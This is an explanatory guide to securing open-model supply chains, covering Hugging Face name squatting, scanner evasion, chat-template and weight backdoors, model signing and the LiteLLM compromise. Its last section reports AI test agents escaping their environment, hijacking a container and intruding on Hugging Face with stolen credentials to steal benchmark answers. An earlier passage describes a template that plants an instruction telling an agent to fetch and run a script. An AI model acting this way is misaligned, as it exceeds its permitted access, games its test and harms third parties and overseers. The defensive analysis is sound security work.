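When a publisher deletes an account, the account's name remains in other people's programs, tutorials and configuration files. If the hub lets someone else register the name, the new owner can create a repository with the old model's name. Programs that still request the model will then receive the new owner's files. This can happen even when users type the name correctly, and a reviewer who checks the name against the documentation will find that it matches.

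Dates can reveal the change. An account or first commit (a recorded change to the files) that is newer than the model's release needs an explanation. A program that requests an exact revision of the old repository should also stop with an error, because the new repository won't contain that revision. These checks are a precaution against a weakness in how names work. None of the campaigns described here is known to have used an abandoned name, and there is no count of victims.

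An organisation account is easy to open, and its owner can copy a company's logo and description. The AI agent's account had an organisation too. `Open-OSS` sounds like a group of open-source volunteers, a plausible publisher for a free OpenAI model. Even a company's exact name proves little if the company publishes under another name or has never joined the hub.

Searching for a better-known repository of the same model doesn't always help. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that Mir2k claimed the names of sought-after models before their official release. Someone who searched for one of those names could have found only the fake, with no original to compare it with. Users can check the developer's own announcement to learn whether the model has been released and which account publishes it.

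A token with write permission lets a program change a repository without the owner's password. If an attacker steals one, the attacker's files appear under the right name, in the right organisation, at the end of a genuine history. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in December 2023 the firm Lasso Security found exposed tokens that gave access to over 600 accounts, including accounts of Google, Meta and Microsoft. The flaw in Hugging Face's conversion tool would also have let attackers send changes in the name of its bot, so it is necessary to read a change even when the sender is familiar.

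The problem persisted in July 2026, when OpenAI reported that its agents had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. People can publish a token without noticing, for instance in a log, a notebook or a folder of code. A stolen token is nearly useless if its owner only allowed it to read public files, but one that can write to a popular model gives the thief a way into every system that loads the newest version.

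After the July intrusion, Hugging Face said it had no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the company also asked users to review their recent activity and replace their tokens. The request still made sense because a change made with a valid token may look like the owner's own work in the platform's records, and the owner is best placed to recognise a change nobody on the team made.

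Publishers can reduce this risk by using read-only tokens for programs that only download, and by searching their files for tokens before uploading them. If a token leaks, the owner has to cancel it. Deleting the file is not enough, because older revisions may still contain the token and someone may have copied it.

### Signals that are harder to fake

The best starting point is a link to the repository from the developer's own website. Anyone can link from a repository to a developer's site, as the Privacy Filter copy did with OpenAI's real documentation, but only someone with control of OpenAI's site could have added a link there to `Open-OSS`.

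Typing the site's known address is also safer than searching for the model. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes fake GitHub projects that appeared among Google's top results. The security firm Check Point saw no sign that the attackers had inflated the projects' star or copy counts on GitHub, and thinks they manipulated the search ranking instead. The downloads included genuine programs signed by OpenAI or Anthropic, but those programs loaded a malicious file packaged with them, so a real signature on one file didn't make the package safe.

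A developer's link can also be unreliable, because an intruder may have changed the website or the page may still point to an account that its owner has deleted. More often, there is no link. All five malicious GGUF models were described as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the model's refusals, and the original developer has little reason to endorse such a version. Many ordinary GGUF conversions also come from volunteers.

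Attackers exploit the demand for converted and altered models. HiddenLayer found six repositories under the account `anthfu`, all uploaded on 24 April, with a script nearly identical to the one in the Privacy Filter copy. Their names combined well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek with terms like "GGUF", "distilled" and "uncensored". An organisation that needs a conversion can avoid relying on an unknown publisher by making its own from the original developer's weights. If it needs an altered model, it has to judge whether to trust the person who altered it, and can't rely on the original developer's reputation.

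A long commit history is harder to produce than a large download count, because it takes time and, ideally, visible work by several people. Account age alone is much weaker evidence. TechRadar reports that JFrog traced the game-cheat Spaces of November 2026 to 175 Hugging Face accounts, most of them registered the year before. All of the pages appeared on one day. The attackers may have registered the accounts early and waited, or obtained them from someone else. Either way, a year of inactivity followed by mass publication in one day is a poor record. The same campaign traded about 340,000 stars on GitHub, roughly 200 for each repository.

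An attacker can also fake a repository's history by copying an old project's or inventing one, because Git, the version-control system behind these repositories, accepts commit dates from the author's machine. If someone has stolen the account, even an honest history is little evidence that the latest change is safe. Reviewers should read the most recent commits most carefully, especially those that touch code, configuration or the chat template. Mir2k's templates changed within days of the upload, so a check at the first download would have missed the trigger.

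A verified organisation is one whose identity the platform has checked. The verification mark works well against lookalikes, since an attacker who copies a logo still has to pass that check. But small laboratories and individual volunteers often lack the mark, so its absence is weak evidence of fraud. The mark also applies to the account rather than to each file, so if a thief uses a member's write token to upload a malicious model, it will appear beside the same mark as the genuine one.

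An organisation can do most of this work once for each publisher instead of leaving it to every developer. It should record the full account name, the page that confirmed it, the date of the check, and who did it. Developers can then copy repository names from the approved list. The reviewer should check the entry again when the account changes its name, a repository moves to a new owner, or someone adds a script to a model that has been stable for months.

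## Scan the files, and know what a scan misses

Files from an approved publisher still need to be scanned, because the publisher can lose control of an access token or upload a bad file. Scanners take little effort to run and catch attacks that resemble known ones. But researchers who tried to evade them have mostly succeeded, and no file scan can reliably detect a model trained to misbehave.

### How scanners work

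Most model scanners use static analysis, which means they read a file without running it. To check a pickle file, a scanner decodes the bytes into the instructions Python would follow, finds the functions they refer to, and looks those functions up in a list.

A denylist contains functions known to be dangerous, such as those that start other programs. Python itself has few of these. But *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) points out that many ordinary library functions call a dangerous one internally, and a denylist misses any that nobody has thought of. An allowlist contains functions known to be safe, and the scanner flags everything else. This is harder to evade, but machine-learning libraries need different functions and keep adding new ones, so the scanner also flags many harmless files. Hugging Face's PickleScan combines the two lists. If a function is on neither,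 PickleScan leaves the decision to the user, who often lacks the knowledge to make it.

Dynamic analysis runs the file on an isolated machine and records its calls to the operating system, such as one to start a program, so the names of the functions matter much less. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one such scanner, ModelTracer, which found 14 malicious models among 12,793. The method needs more computing power than static analysis, and it shows only what the file did during that run, so it can miss malware that delays its harmful actions. According to Faisal, the Windows program hidden in the Mir2k models checks for virtual machines and analysis tools before it continues.

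PyTorch's `weights_only` mode also uses an allowlist, but it checks the file during loading, so it can block a forbidden function before it runs, while a scanner can only warn about it.

### What Hugging Face runs

In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues listed five scanners on Hugging Face. Three examine model files: PickleScan, a scanner from JFrog, and Guardian, from the security firm Protect AI. The other two, ClamAV and VirusTotal, look for known malware of any kind. The researchers do not class any of the five as dynamic.

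The virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick, which cites Hugging Face's documentation. One of the Mir2k models has nine billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each. But size was probably not the only problem, because Faisal reports that neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the files when Malspark, the project behind the November scan, tested them.

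Hugging Face shows scan results on a repository's pages, but a warning can be hard to interpret. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `flair/ner-english-fast`, a model that finds names in English text and has over a million downloads. Its page carried a warning about suspicious functions. The researchers concluded that the model was harmless after going through the file's operations and then the source code of the library that made it, work that few users will do for each model they try.

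### How often attacks get through

*Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (Help Net Security, 2025) describes two malicious models that stayed on Hugging Face for more than eight months, apparently unnoticed, before the security firm ReversingLabs reported them. Their pickle files were damaged partway through. The scanner PickleScan reported an error at the damaged point and failed to flag the dangerous functions before it. Python runs pickle instructions in order, so it would have run the harmful ones before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner's handling of broken files.

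Liu and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically. They traced how five widely used libraries load models, searched for places where a scanner and a library treat the same file differently, and built test files to confirm what they found. They ran these against four scanners and found three kinds of failure:

- **Unknown loading routes.** The libraries had 22 routes by which a model file could end in pickle being opened, often through an archive or a compressed file. All the scanners missed 19 of them.
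- **Errors in the scanner.** Nine kinds of malformed input made a scanner stop or crash, and seven of these got past all four scanners.
- **Missing entries in the lists.** The researchers found 133 library functions that could run an attacker's code. Nearly all went undetected by most scanners, and 89% got past the best one.

These figures come from files that experts built to evade scanners, and an ordinary criminal's files may be easier to catch. The figures are also out of date. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, and when Pradhan and colleagues later tested one of the published samples, six of eight scanners caught it.

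But *ShadowPickle* also shows that an updated list may help little. Its most successful attack works because scanners approve a function by its name without checking that the name still leads to the original code. The attack had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners and also got past the checks of four hubs. In a side-by-side comparison, one sample passed every scanner shown, including those that Hugging Face runs. Running several scanners therefore protects less than it seems to, because they can share the same flaw.

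The attack also got past PyTorch's restricted mode. Pradhan and colleagues believe it is the first to do so, although CVE-2025-32434 had already let attackers bypass the mode in versions before 2.6. Their proposed changes raised the mode's F1 score, a single measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by 19%. A team that has to open pickle files from strangers should do so on an isolated machine, even with restricted mode on.

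If a scanner misses 89% of a certain kind of attack, a clean result lowers the chance that a file contains that kind of attack by only about a tenth. If it misses 63%, a clean result lowers the chance by a little over a third.

### A separate list for each library

Safetensors would make most of this scanning unnecessary, but pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 45% contained a pickle model, and 21% contained only pickle models. Of the 100 most downloaded, 29 were in pickle format only.

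PyTorch's restricted mode can't open all pickle models. Researchers traced the functions used in 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of those 1,426 (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that restricted mode forbids. Some libraries, such as flair, respond by turning restricted mode off for all users.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, replaces the single allowlist with one for each library. It works in two steps:

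1. It analyses the library's source code, without running it, to find out which kinds of object the library's models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them.
2. When a user opens a model made with that library, PickleBall takes the place of Python's pickle module and permits only those functions.

Only models made with flair can then use the functions flair needs. The researchers tested this on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for the test. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and opened 79.8% of the harmless ones, refusing about 51. PyTorch's restricted mode opened 22% fewer harmless models. PickleBall added about 2.6% to the running time.

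Blocking 84 out of 84 is a good result, but the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still try to do harm with functions the library needs. The test also predates *ShadowPickle*, so it doesn't show whether PickleBall would withstand that attack. Refusing one harmless model in five will tempt users to turn the tool off, unless someone in the organisation is responsible for handling refusals.

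### The Malspark scan of November 2026

GGUF files need different checks, because the danger lies in the chat template or in data that doesn't belong to the model. Düzgün, who ran the Malspark scan, explains that a scanner can find such data by using the file's header and tensor table to calculate exactly where the last tensor ends. Anything after that point is surplus. Attackers can't hide a program this way in safetensors files, because the loader rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly.

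On 26 November, the scan found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, two from the account Mir2k and three from timdedid. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,488 and 458 of their 2,428 downloads to the two Mir2k models and the other 482 to the three timdedid models. Faisal gives a later count of 2,807, because downloads continued until Hugging Face disabled the repositories.

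The Mir2k files show why earlier checks failed. The first file had about half a megabyte of filler after the hidden program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have found nothing suspicious. In the second, the program was compressed and no longer had a recognisable signature.

The timdedid models were three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised to security workers. They contained no hidden program, but their template added a false system instruction whenever the user's latest message contained the words "What is". If an AI agent could run commands, the instruction told it to download and run a script. This worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission.

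Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, and KIberblick found the matching timdedid file on Ollama. Both facts support the findings. KIberblick did not test Malspark's scanning tool, gguf-radar, and recommends reading its code and running it in isolation.

The scan had several blind spots:

- It counted what was public on one day. The AI agent's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier, could not appear in it.
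- The five are all GGUF models, so the result is no estimate of how many malicious pickle files or Python scripts the hub contains.
- Düzgün's tool looks for hidden data and suspicious templates. It doesn't test how the weights behave, and when it rebuilds a clean file it keeps the weights unchanged, along with anything an attacker has trained into them.
- Malspark could not recover the script that the timdedid template asked for, so nobody knows what it would have done.

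A template that only slants the model's answers would probably be harder to spot than one containing a command, so five is best read as a minimum.

### What an alert is worth

If these five were the only malicious repositories among the 226,310, a scanner that found all five and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise about 231 alerts. About 226 of those would be false alarms, so an alert would have about a 2% chance of being right.

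The scanner in this example is better than any the researchers tested, but most of its alerts are still false because malicious repositories are so rare. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could flag at most about one in 45,000 harmless repositories.

The same scanner is much more useful on a riskier group of files. The first row below uses the Malspark count, and the other two use invented rates for comparison.

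| Share of repositories that are malicious | Real alerts per 100,000 repositories | False alarms per 100,000 | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 226,310 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |

An alert about an "uncensored" conversion from a week-old account therefore deserves more attention than the same alert about a model that a known laboratory published years ago. This is a good reason to check the publisher before reading the scan result.

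A platform also has far more alerts to investigate than a company does. Hugging Face would have to investigate hundreds of alerts to find five attacks. At the same false-alarm rate, a company that loads 50 new models a year would get one false alarm in about 20 years, so it can easily stop and investigate every one. It should expect far more false alarms with pickle files, because 15% of the popular pickle-only repositories need functions that PyTorch doesn't permit.

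Published totals don't separate attacks from other alerts. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. Hugging Face has fewer than four million model repositories, and Nguyen and colleagues describe what looks like the same work as four million scans of 1.4 million repositories. If so, nearly 4% of the repositories had an issue. Most of these are very unlikely to be attacks, because a scanner may flag a model whose format or functions could be dangerous even if its publisher meant no harm.

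### When users never see the flag

A correct flag helps only if it reaches the person or program that loads the model. Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models in public code, and the flags all came from Protect AI's public database, whose results Hugging Face displays. But a programmer who copies a model's name from a tutorial may never open the page with the warning.

The researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code, to see what programs do with a model's name. They converted each file into a graph that shows how values move through the program, replaced the model's name with a marker, and searched for recurring structures around it. The name went directly into a loading function, passed through a variable or another function first, or was used only under some condition. None of these patterns included a step that looked up a scan result or checked the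 file before loading it.

A model's warning also doesn't carry over when someone trains the model further and publishes the result in a new repository under a new name. Some of the derived models that the study found had inherited the unsafe file format. An organisation should therefore scan the files it is about to use as part of its own download process, and that process should stop when the scanner raises an alert.

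### Behaviour trained into the weights

Someone who trains a model can teach it to behave normally until a certain phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. The model might then write insecure code or recommend a particular website. This is a backdoor in the weights, and nothing except the model needs to run on the user's machine.

A file scanner has nothing to look for here, because the behaviour comes from the combined effect of many numbers, none of which is suspicious by itself. The file names no forbidden function, contains no surplus data, and has the same structure as a legitimate model. Comparing it with the original will show that the weights were changed, but every legitimate adaptation changes them too. Protect AI's database has a category for backdoors, but Nguyen and colleagues define it as hidden changes to the network's architecture, which are easier for a scanner to find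 than changes in its numbers. Hiding a program in the numbers is a different attack. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant digits of the weights, where it would do nothing until other software extracted it.

Tests of a full-precision model can miss bad behaviour that appears only after its weights are rounded. GGUF models are usually quantised, meaning that their weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Many slightly different values round to the same number, so an attacker can make a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantised. *Mind the Gap* demonstrates this with three language models and nine types of GGUF quantisation. The full-precision and quantised versions differed by 88.7 percentage points in writing insecure code, 85.0 in inserting content of the attacker's choice, and 30.1 in refusing harmless requests.

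These are laboratory results, but they show the limits of two common precautions. Testing the full-precision model is not enough if the organisation will run a quantised one. Converting the weights in-house is safe only if they come from a trustworthy developer, because converting an attacker's weights would bring out the bad behaviour.

Some backdoors are in the chat template rather than the weights, though they look the same to a user. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports trigger-phrase backdoors of this kind across 18 models and four programs for running them. The attacker doesn't need access to training, only the ability to change the template and redistribute the file. Restoring the original developer's template removes this kind of backdoor, but not one in the weights.

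### What a behavioural test can show

A behavioural test runs the model on chosen prompts and examines what it does. It can reveal bad behaviour that is frequent or has a common trigger. One prompt would have exposed the final Mir2k models, because every reply began with a command. A few questions starting with "What is" would probably have exposed the timdedid models, if the tester gave them a simulated command tool and recorded what they tried to do with it.

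The test has to use the exact file, quantisation, chat template and loading program that the organisation will use. The tester should also save the full text that the model receives, because an added instruction is visible there even when the model ignores it. For a model that writes code, the tester can give the same tasks to the original developer's version and compare the security flaws in the two sets of code.

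If a model handles 3,000 randomly chosen prompts without misbehaving, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind. That is useful for ordinary work, but it is hardly any evidence about whether the model has a trigger that an attacker chose because it would not turn up in ordinary prompts.

A tester cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing 1,000 of them a second would take about 4,000 years. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour each time, which is hard if it is a subtle error in a long program. If one hidden failure would be serious, it is safer to get the weights from a developer with a reputation to lose, and to limit what the model can do without a person's approval.

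## Fix the version, and secure the packages and machines around it

A review or scan covers only the files examined, and the publisher can change them afterwards, as Mir2k did. Five steps between approval and the first run make it much more likely that an organisation loads the files it approved, and limit the damage if the approval was a mistake.

| Step | What it stops | What it does not stop |
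|---|---|---|
| Record the exact commit, and request only that one | Later changes by the publisher or by a thief with a stolen write token | Anything harmful already in that commit |
| Compute a hash of every file | Damage or substitution after approval | A file that was harmful when the reviewer hashed it |
| Check the signature, if there is one | Changes since signing; files from anyone other than the expected signer | A dishonest or careless signer; a stolen signing key |
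| Copy the files to an internal store | Deletion or replacement on the hub | An intruder who can write to the store |
| Load the files on a machine without secrets or open internet access | Theft of tokens and data by code that runs during loading | Code that waits until production; bad behaviour by the model |

### Commits and hashes

Hubs such as Hugging Face identify each commit by a 40-character hash that Git computes from the repository's contents and history. A branch name such as `main` normally points to the newest commit, and an owner can move a tag such as `v1.0` to a different commit, so neither is a safe substitute for the hash. Transformers and Diffusers accept the full hash in their `revision` setting.

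A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. The usual method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The reviewer should hash every file after scanning it, including the configuration and chat template, and keep the list of hashes where the download process cannot change it. Each server can then hash its own copy and check it against the list before loading anything.

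The commit identifier specifies which version the hub should send, and the hashes let the organisation check which files it received and whether they have changed since. A hash copied from the repository's page is weak evidence of who made the file, because an attacker who replaces the file can often replace the hash as well.

### How model signing works

A signature connects a list of hashes to a signer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It works with any model format and any size of model:

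1. The publisher's software computes a hash for each file in the model's folder.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result in a separate signature file, leaving the model files unchanged.
4. The user's software hashes the downloaded files again, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

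One signature therefore covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and every other file in the folder. The user's software should also reject any file the manifest doesn't list, such as a Python script added later.

Publishers can sign with their own keys or with certificates issued by their company. They can also use Sigstore, a free signing service that connects a signature to an existing online account, so they don't have to guard a permanent key. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore's public log of signatures helps outsiders check them.

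The user has to specify whose signature to expect. The owner of `Open-OSS` could have signed the fake Privacy Filter, and the signature would have been valid for that owner. The check would have failed only if the user had required OpenAI's signature. A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe, so signed files still need scanning and testing.

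An organisation can also use its own key to sign the models it has approved, and set up its servers to refuse all others. This protects against changes to models in the internal store, even if the original publisher never signed them. The signing key should be on a different machine from the store, or an intruder could replace a model and sign the replacement.

### Who signs models

The clearest case of adoption is NVIDIA, which has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also names Google's Kaggle, where it worked on a prototype that signs models automatically as authors upload them. This saves authors work, but the system might also sign a file that a thief uploads through a stolen account.

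Neither example gives a rate for Hugging Face, but a team that uses it should expect many unsigned repositories. Signing is uncommon even in ordinary software, where the tools are much older. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits in a large collection of public code. The signed commits came disproportionately from prominent and security-conscious developers. A missing signature is therefore poor evidence of an attack, unless the publisher normally signs its models.

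### Signed weights and quantised copies

A developer's signature on a model may not cover the file that people run. Users of local models often download a quantised GGUF file that a volunteer made from the developer's weights. The volunteer can sign the GGUF file, but that only proves who made it. To show that the volunteer converted the weights faithfully, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

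In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether outsiders had enough information to reproduce GGUF model files. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, two of which had no GGUF weights. The source materials were available for 148 of the other 198, but no repository recorded the full build environment needed, which includes the compiler, the processor type and the settings for arithmetic. GGUF has no field for this information, and only 19 model cards gave the version of the conversion program. By comparison, Debian, a version of Linux, has made over 96% of its packages reproducible in its tests.

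The environment matters because some machines round twice when they multiply and add, while others combine the two operations and round once. This tiny difference can change the scales the converter selects and therefore the bytes it stores.

The files can often be reproduced once the missing facts are known. In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any file of the common Q4_K_M type from the model cards alone. They reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary x86 processors after supplying the arithmetic setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for rounding each tensor. A single compiler setting also made the results identical on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

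This strengthens the case for converting weights in-house. The organisation knows its own settings, can record them, and can repeat the conversion on a second machine. An exact match between the two outputs shows that the conversion was not tampered with, but the original weights could still have been.

### What a bill of materials lists

A bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a piece of software or a model. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by the GitHub user ralphbean, lists its contents as components, training datasets, foundation models and dependencies. A foundation model here is the existing model that someone trained further to make the new one. CycloneDX, a standard format for these inventories, has a version for machine learning.

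Publishers often leave out the facts that a bill of materials would need. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.1% of 1.92 million Hugging Face models declare their training datasets, and 29.6% name a base model. Some models have no base model, but every trained model had training data. In a set of 6,664 models, 93.4% had no separate licence file.

An organisation can still write its own bill for each approved model and mark the gaps as unknown. It should include:

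- the full repository name, the commit and the hash of every file;
- the base model, training data and licence, as far as the publisher states them;
- for a converted model, the source weights, the conversion program and its settings, and any calibration data used to guide the rounding;
- the exact versions of the loading library and all the packages it needs;
- the systems that use the model, and the person responsible for it.

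The last two entries are the most useful in an emergency. When researchers announced the flaws in Diffusers, a company with good bills of materials could have searched them for versions before 0.38.0 and known which systems to repair first. A bill of materials does not detect malware, and it soon becomes misleading unless the deployment process updates it automatically.

### The first run

The administrator should first load the model on a new virtual machine that contains nothing of value except the model and the loading software. The machine needs no hub token, because the files come from the internal store. It should also have no cloud credentials, remote-login keys or shared folders. Cloud machines can often request temporary credentials from an internal address, so the administrator must also block that address.

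A firewall outside the virtual machine should block all outgoing connections except those the test needs, because hostile code with administrator rights might switch off a firewall inside the machine. Hugging Face's libraries have an offline mode that helps show whether any files are missing, but malicious code can ignore it.

The tester should record every attempted connection and every program that starts. Any attempt to reach the internet needs an explanation before the model goes further, though it may only be an ordinary library looking for updates. A first run with no suspicious activity is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because malware can wait before acting or, like the Mir2k program, first check whether it is running in a virtual machine. The production machine should therefore have only the credentials and connections the model needs for its work.

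The loading library also has to be up to date, since the Diffusers flaws affected models in local folders too.

### How attackers published a bad LiteLLM

These steps protect the model, but the packages around it can be as dangerous. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives programs one way to call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. The machine running it often holds keys for several of those providers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports that LiteLLM was downloaded 95 million times in the month before the attack.

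On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, to PyPI, and they added 1.82.8 soon afterwards. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain how they think it happened (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026).

LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy, a security scanner, without fixing its version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, so the build system fetched and ran a malicious copy. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The malicious scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload packages directly to PyPI.

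The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, and the company found no malicious code in the main branch on GitHub. Someone could have reviewed and approved the source there, then installed different code from PyPI.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the gateway itself. Version 1.82.8 also included a type of file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the code could run in programs that never used LiteLLM. The security firm Integrity360 reports that this mechanism accidentally started so many copies of itself that it crashed a system at FutureSearch, whose staff then discovered the attack. Without the crash, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer.

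### How long it lasted and who was harmed

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. That is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, which puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, 69 minutes after the first upload. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, so the quarantine presumably came later. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, and investigators should use this wider window too.

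The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, remote-login keys and the settings where programs often keep API keys. Willison (2026) reproduces part of its target list, which also included command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware could spread through Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers.

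None of these accounts includes a reliable count of victims. FutureSearch had a system crash but reports that none of its users were affected, and LiteLLM names no organisation that lost data. NetSPI's figure implies an average of about 88,000 LiteLLM downloads in 40 minutes. Many of those would have been older versions or repeat installations on the same systems, so there were probably far fewer victims. But a stolen key can remain useful for months, and its owner may never connect a later theft with LiteLLM.

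The official channels were unreliable during the attack. According to FutureSearch, the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. Users who suspect a compromise should check with the package registry or independent researchers as well as the project's own page.

LiteLLM told anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential on the affected machine. Removing the package was not enough, because the attackers might already have copied the credentials.

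### Pinning packages and waiting before an upgrade

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, were not affected because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. People who installed LiteLLM from PyPI without specifying a version could receive the malicious one. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could also receive it if another package they installed depended on it.

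A lock file guards against both routes. It lists every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, with an exact version and preferably a hash, and the installer rejects anything that does not match. But a developer who updated the lock file during the attack could have recorded the malicious version and its hash.

Waiting a few days before accepting a new release reduces that risk. Even a one-day delay would have kept both bad versions out, since PyPI removed them the same day. But a delay also leaves known security flaws open for longer, so urgent fixes need an exception. For those, someone should read the advisory, confirm the fixed version from a second source and approve it by hand.

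LiteLLM adopted or planned similar measures for its own build system. It is separating tests, security scans and publishing from one another, replacing permanent release passwords with short-lived credentials, fixing the versions of its tools, and adding a waiting period. The first three changes address all the failures that Dholakia and Jaff identified.

The company has also signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0. It recommends fetching the public key from a fixed commit, because a release tag can be trusted only while the rules protecting it hold. Checking the signature would expose an image uploaded with stolen publishing credentials, unless the thief had also taken the signing key.

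### Why a package proxy concentrates trust

Many organisations install packages through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches them from public registries and stores copies. It gives administrators one place to enforce approved versions and waiting periods. Its records can also show which machines downloaded a bad release.

But all those machines trust the proxy. If an intruder changes one stored package, every machine that requests it may install the altered copy. The proxy can also keep supplying a malicious version after the public registry has deleted it, so administrators need to search its storage for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and remove them. The proxy also connects internal machines to outside registries, so a flaw in it may open a path between them.

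OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its agents caused a package proxy to store an attacker's container image under a trusted name. OpenAI found no sign that anyone ran the image. The proxy was Artifactory, made by JFrog, whose security researchers also study malicious models.

JFrog rates the flaw, CVE-2026-66384, as medium severity and fixed it in versions 7.146.35 and 7.161.16. On the same day in August, it published two more serious flaws that could put untrusted content or false package information into the proxy's storage. One required no login. On 28 August, it announced a critical flaw, CVE-2026-82329, that could give administrator rights to anyone able to reach the server over the network. It fixed that flaw in 7.146.38 and 7.161.20, so a team that installed only the first fix remained exposed.

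JFrog announced in July 2026 that it had protected its cloud customers against the flaws OpenAI had reported by then (*Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model*, 2026). Organisations that run Artifactory themselves had to install the update.

Settings can reduce the risk but do not replace upgrades. JFrog warned that attackers could combine several of the July flaws into a critical attack if the administrator allowed anonymous access, which is off by default (ToolsLib, 2026). The critical flaw announced in August affected the default configuration, so leaving anonymous access off would not have been enough. Machines that only install packages should have read-only access to the proxy.

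Hashes help here if the list of approved hashes is kept outside the proxy. A server that requests a container image by its hash will reject a different image, even if the proxy stores it under the right name, but a server that requests the image only by name doesn't make this check.

OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around each sandbox and another around the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services those machines can reach. A smaller organisation can apply the same idea to a model's first run by installing all the packages beforehand and then disconnecting the machine from the proxy.

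## Process strangers' uploads: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An organisation can load a suspicious model once, on an isolated machine, before deciding whether to use it, but a hub's dataset workers open files from anyone with an account, usually before any person has looked at them. In July 2026, AI agents uploaded datasets that exploited Hugging Face's dataset workers, and from there reached the company's production clusters, internal network and source code.

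### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. According to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, the test used ExploitGym, a collection of 898 real vulnerabilities assembled by a group led from the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, to measure their full ability. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, took part in the intrusion, and the research model did most of the work.

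The agents reached the public internet through a flaw in an internal package server. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions to their test. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by stealing the answers.

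The agents worked from an application for testing code, which a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had published and anyone could use without logging in. They took full control of the container it ran in but did not breach Modal's own platform. The container had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal systems, so the agents had to get in by uploading files, as ordinary users do. They could upload under other people's names because the 14 exposed credentials that one agent found on 10 July belonged to accounts with write access.

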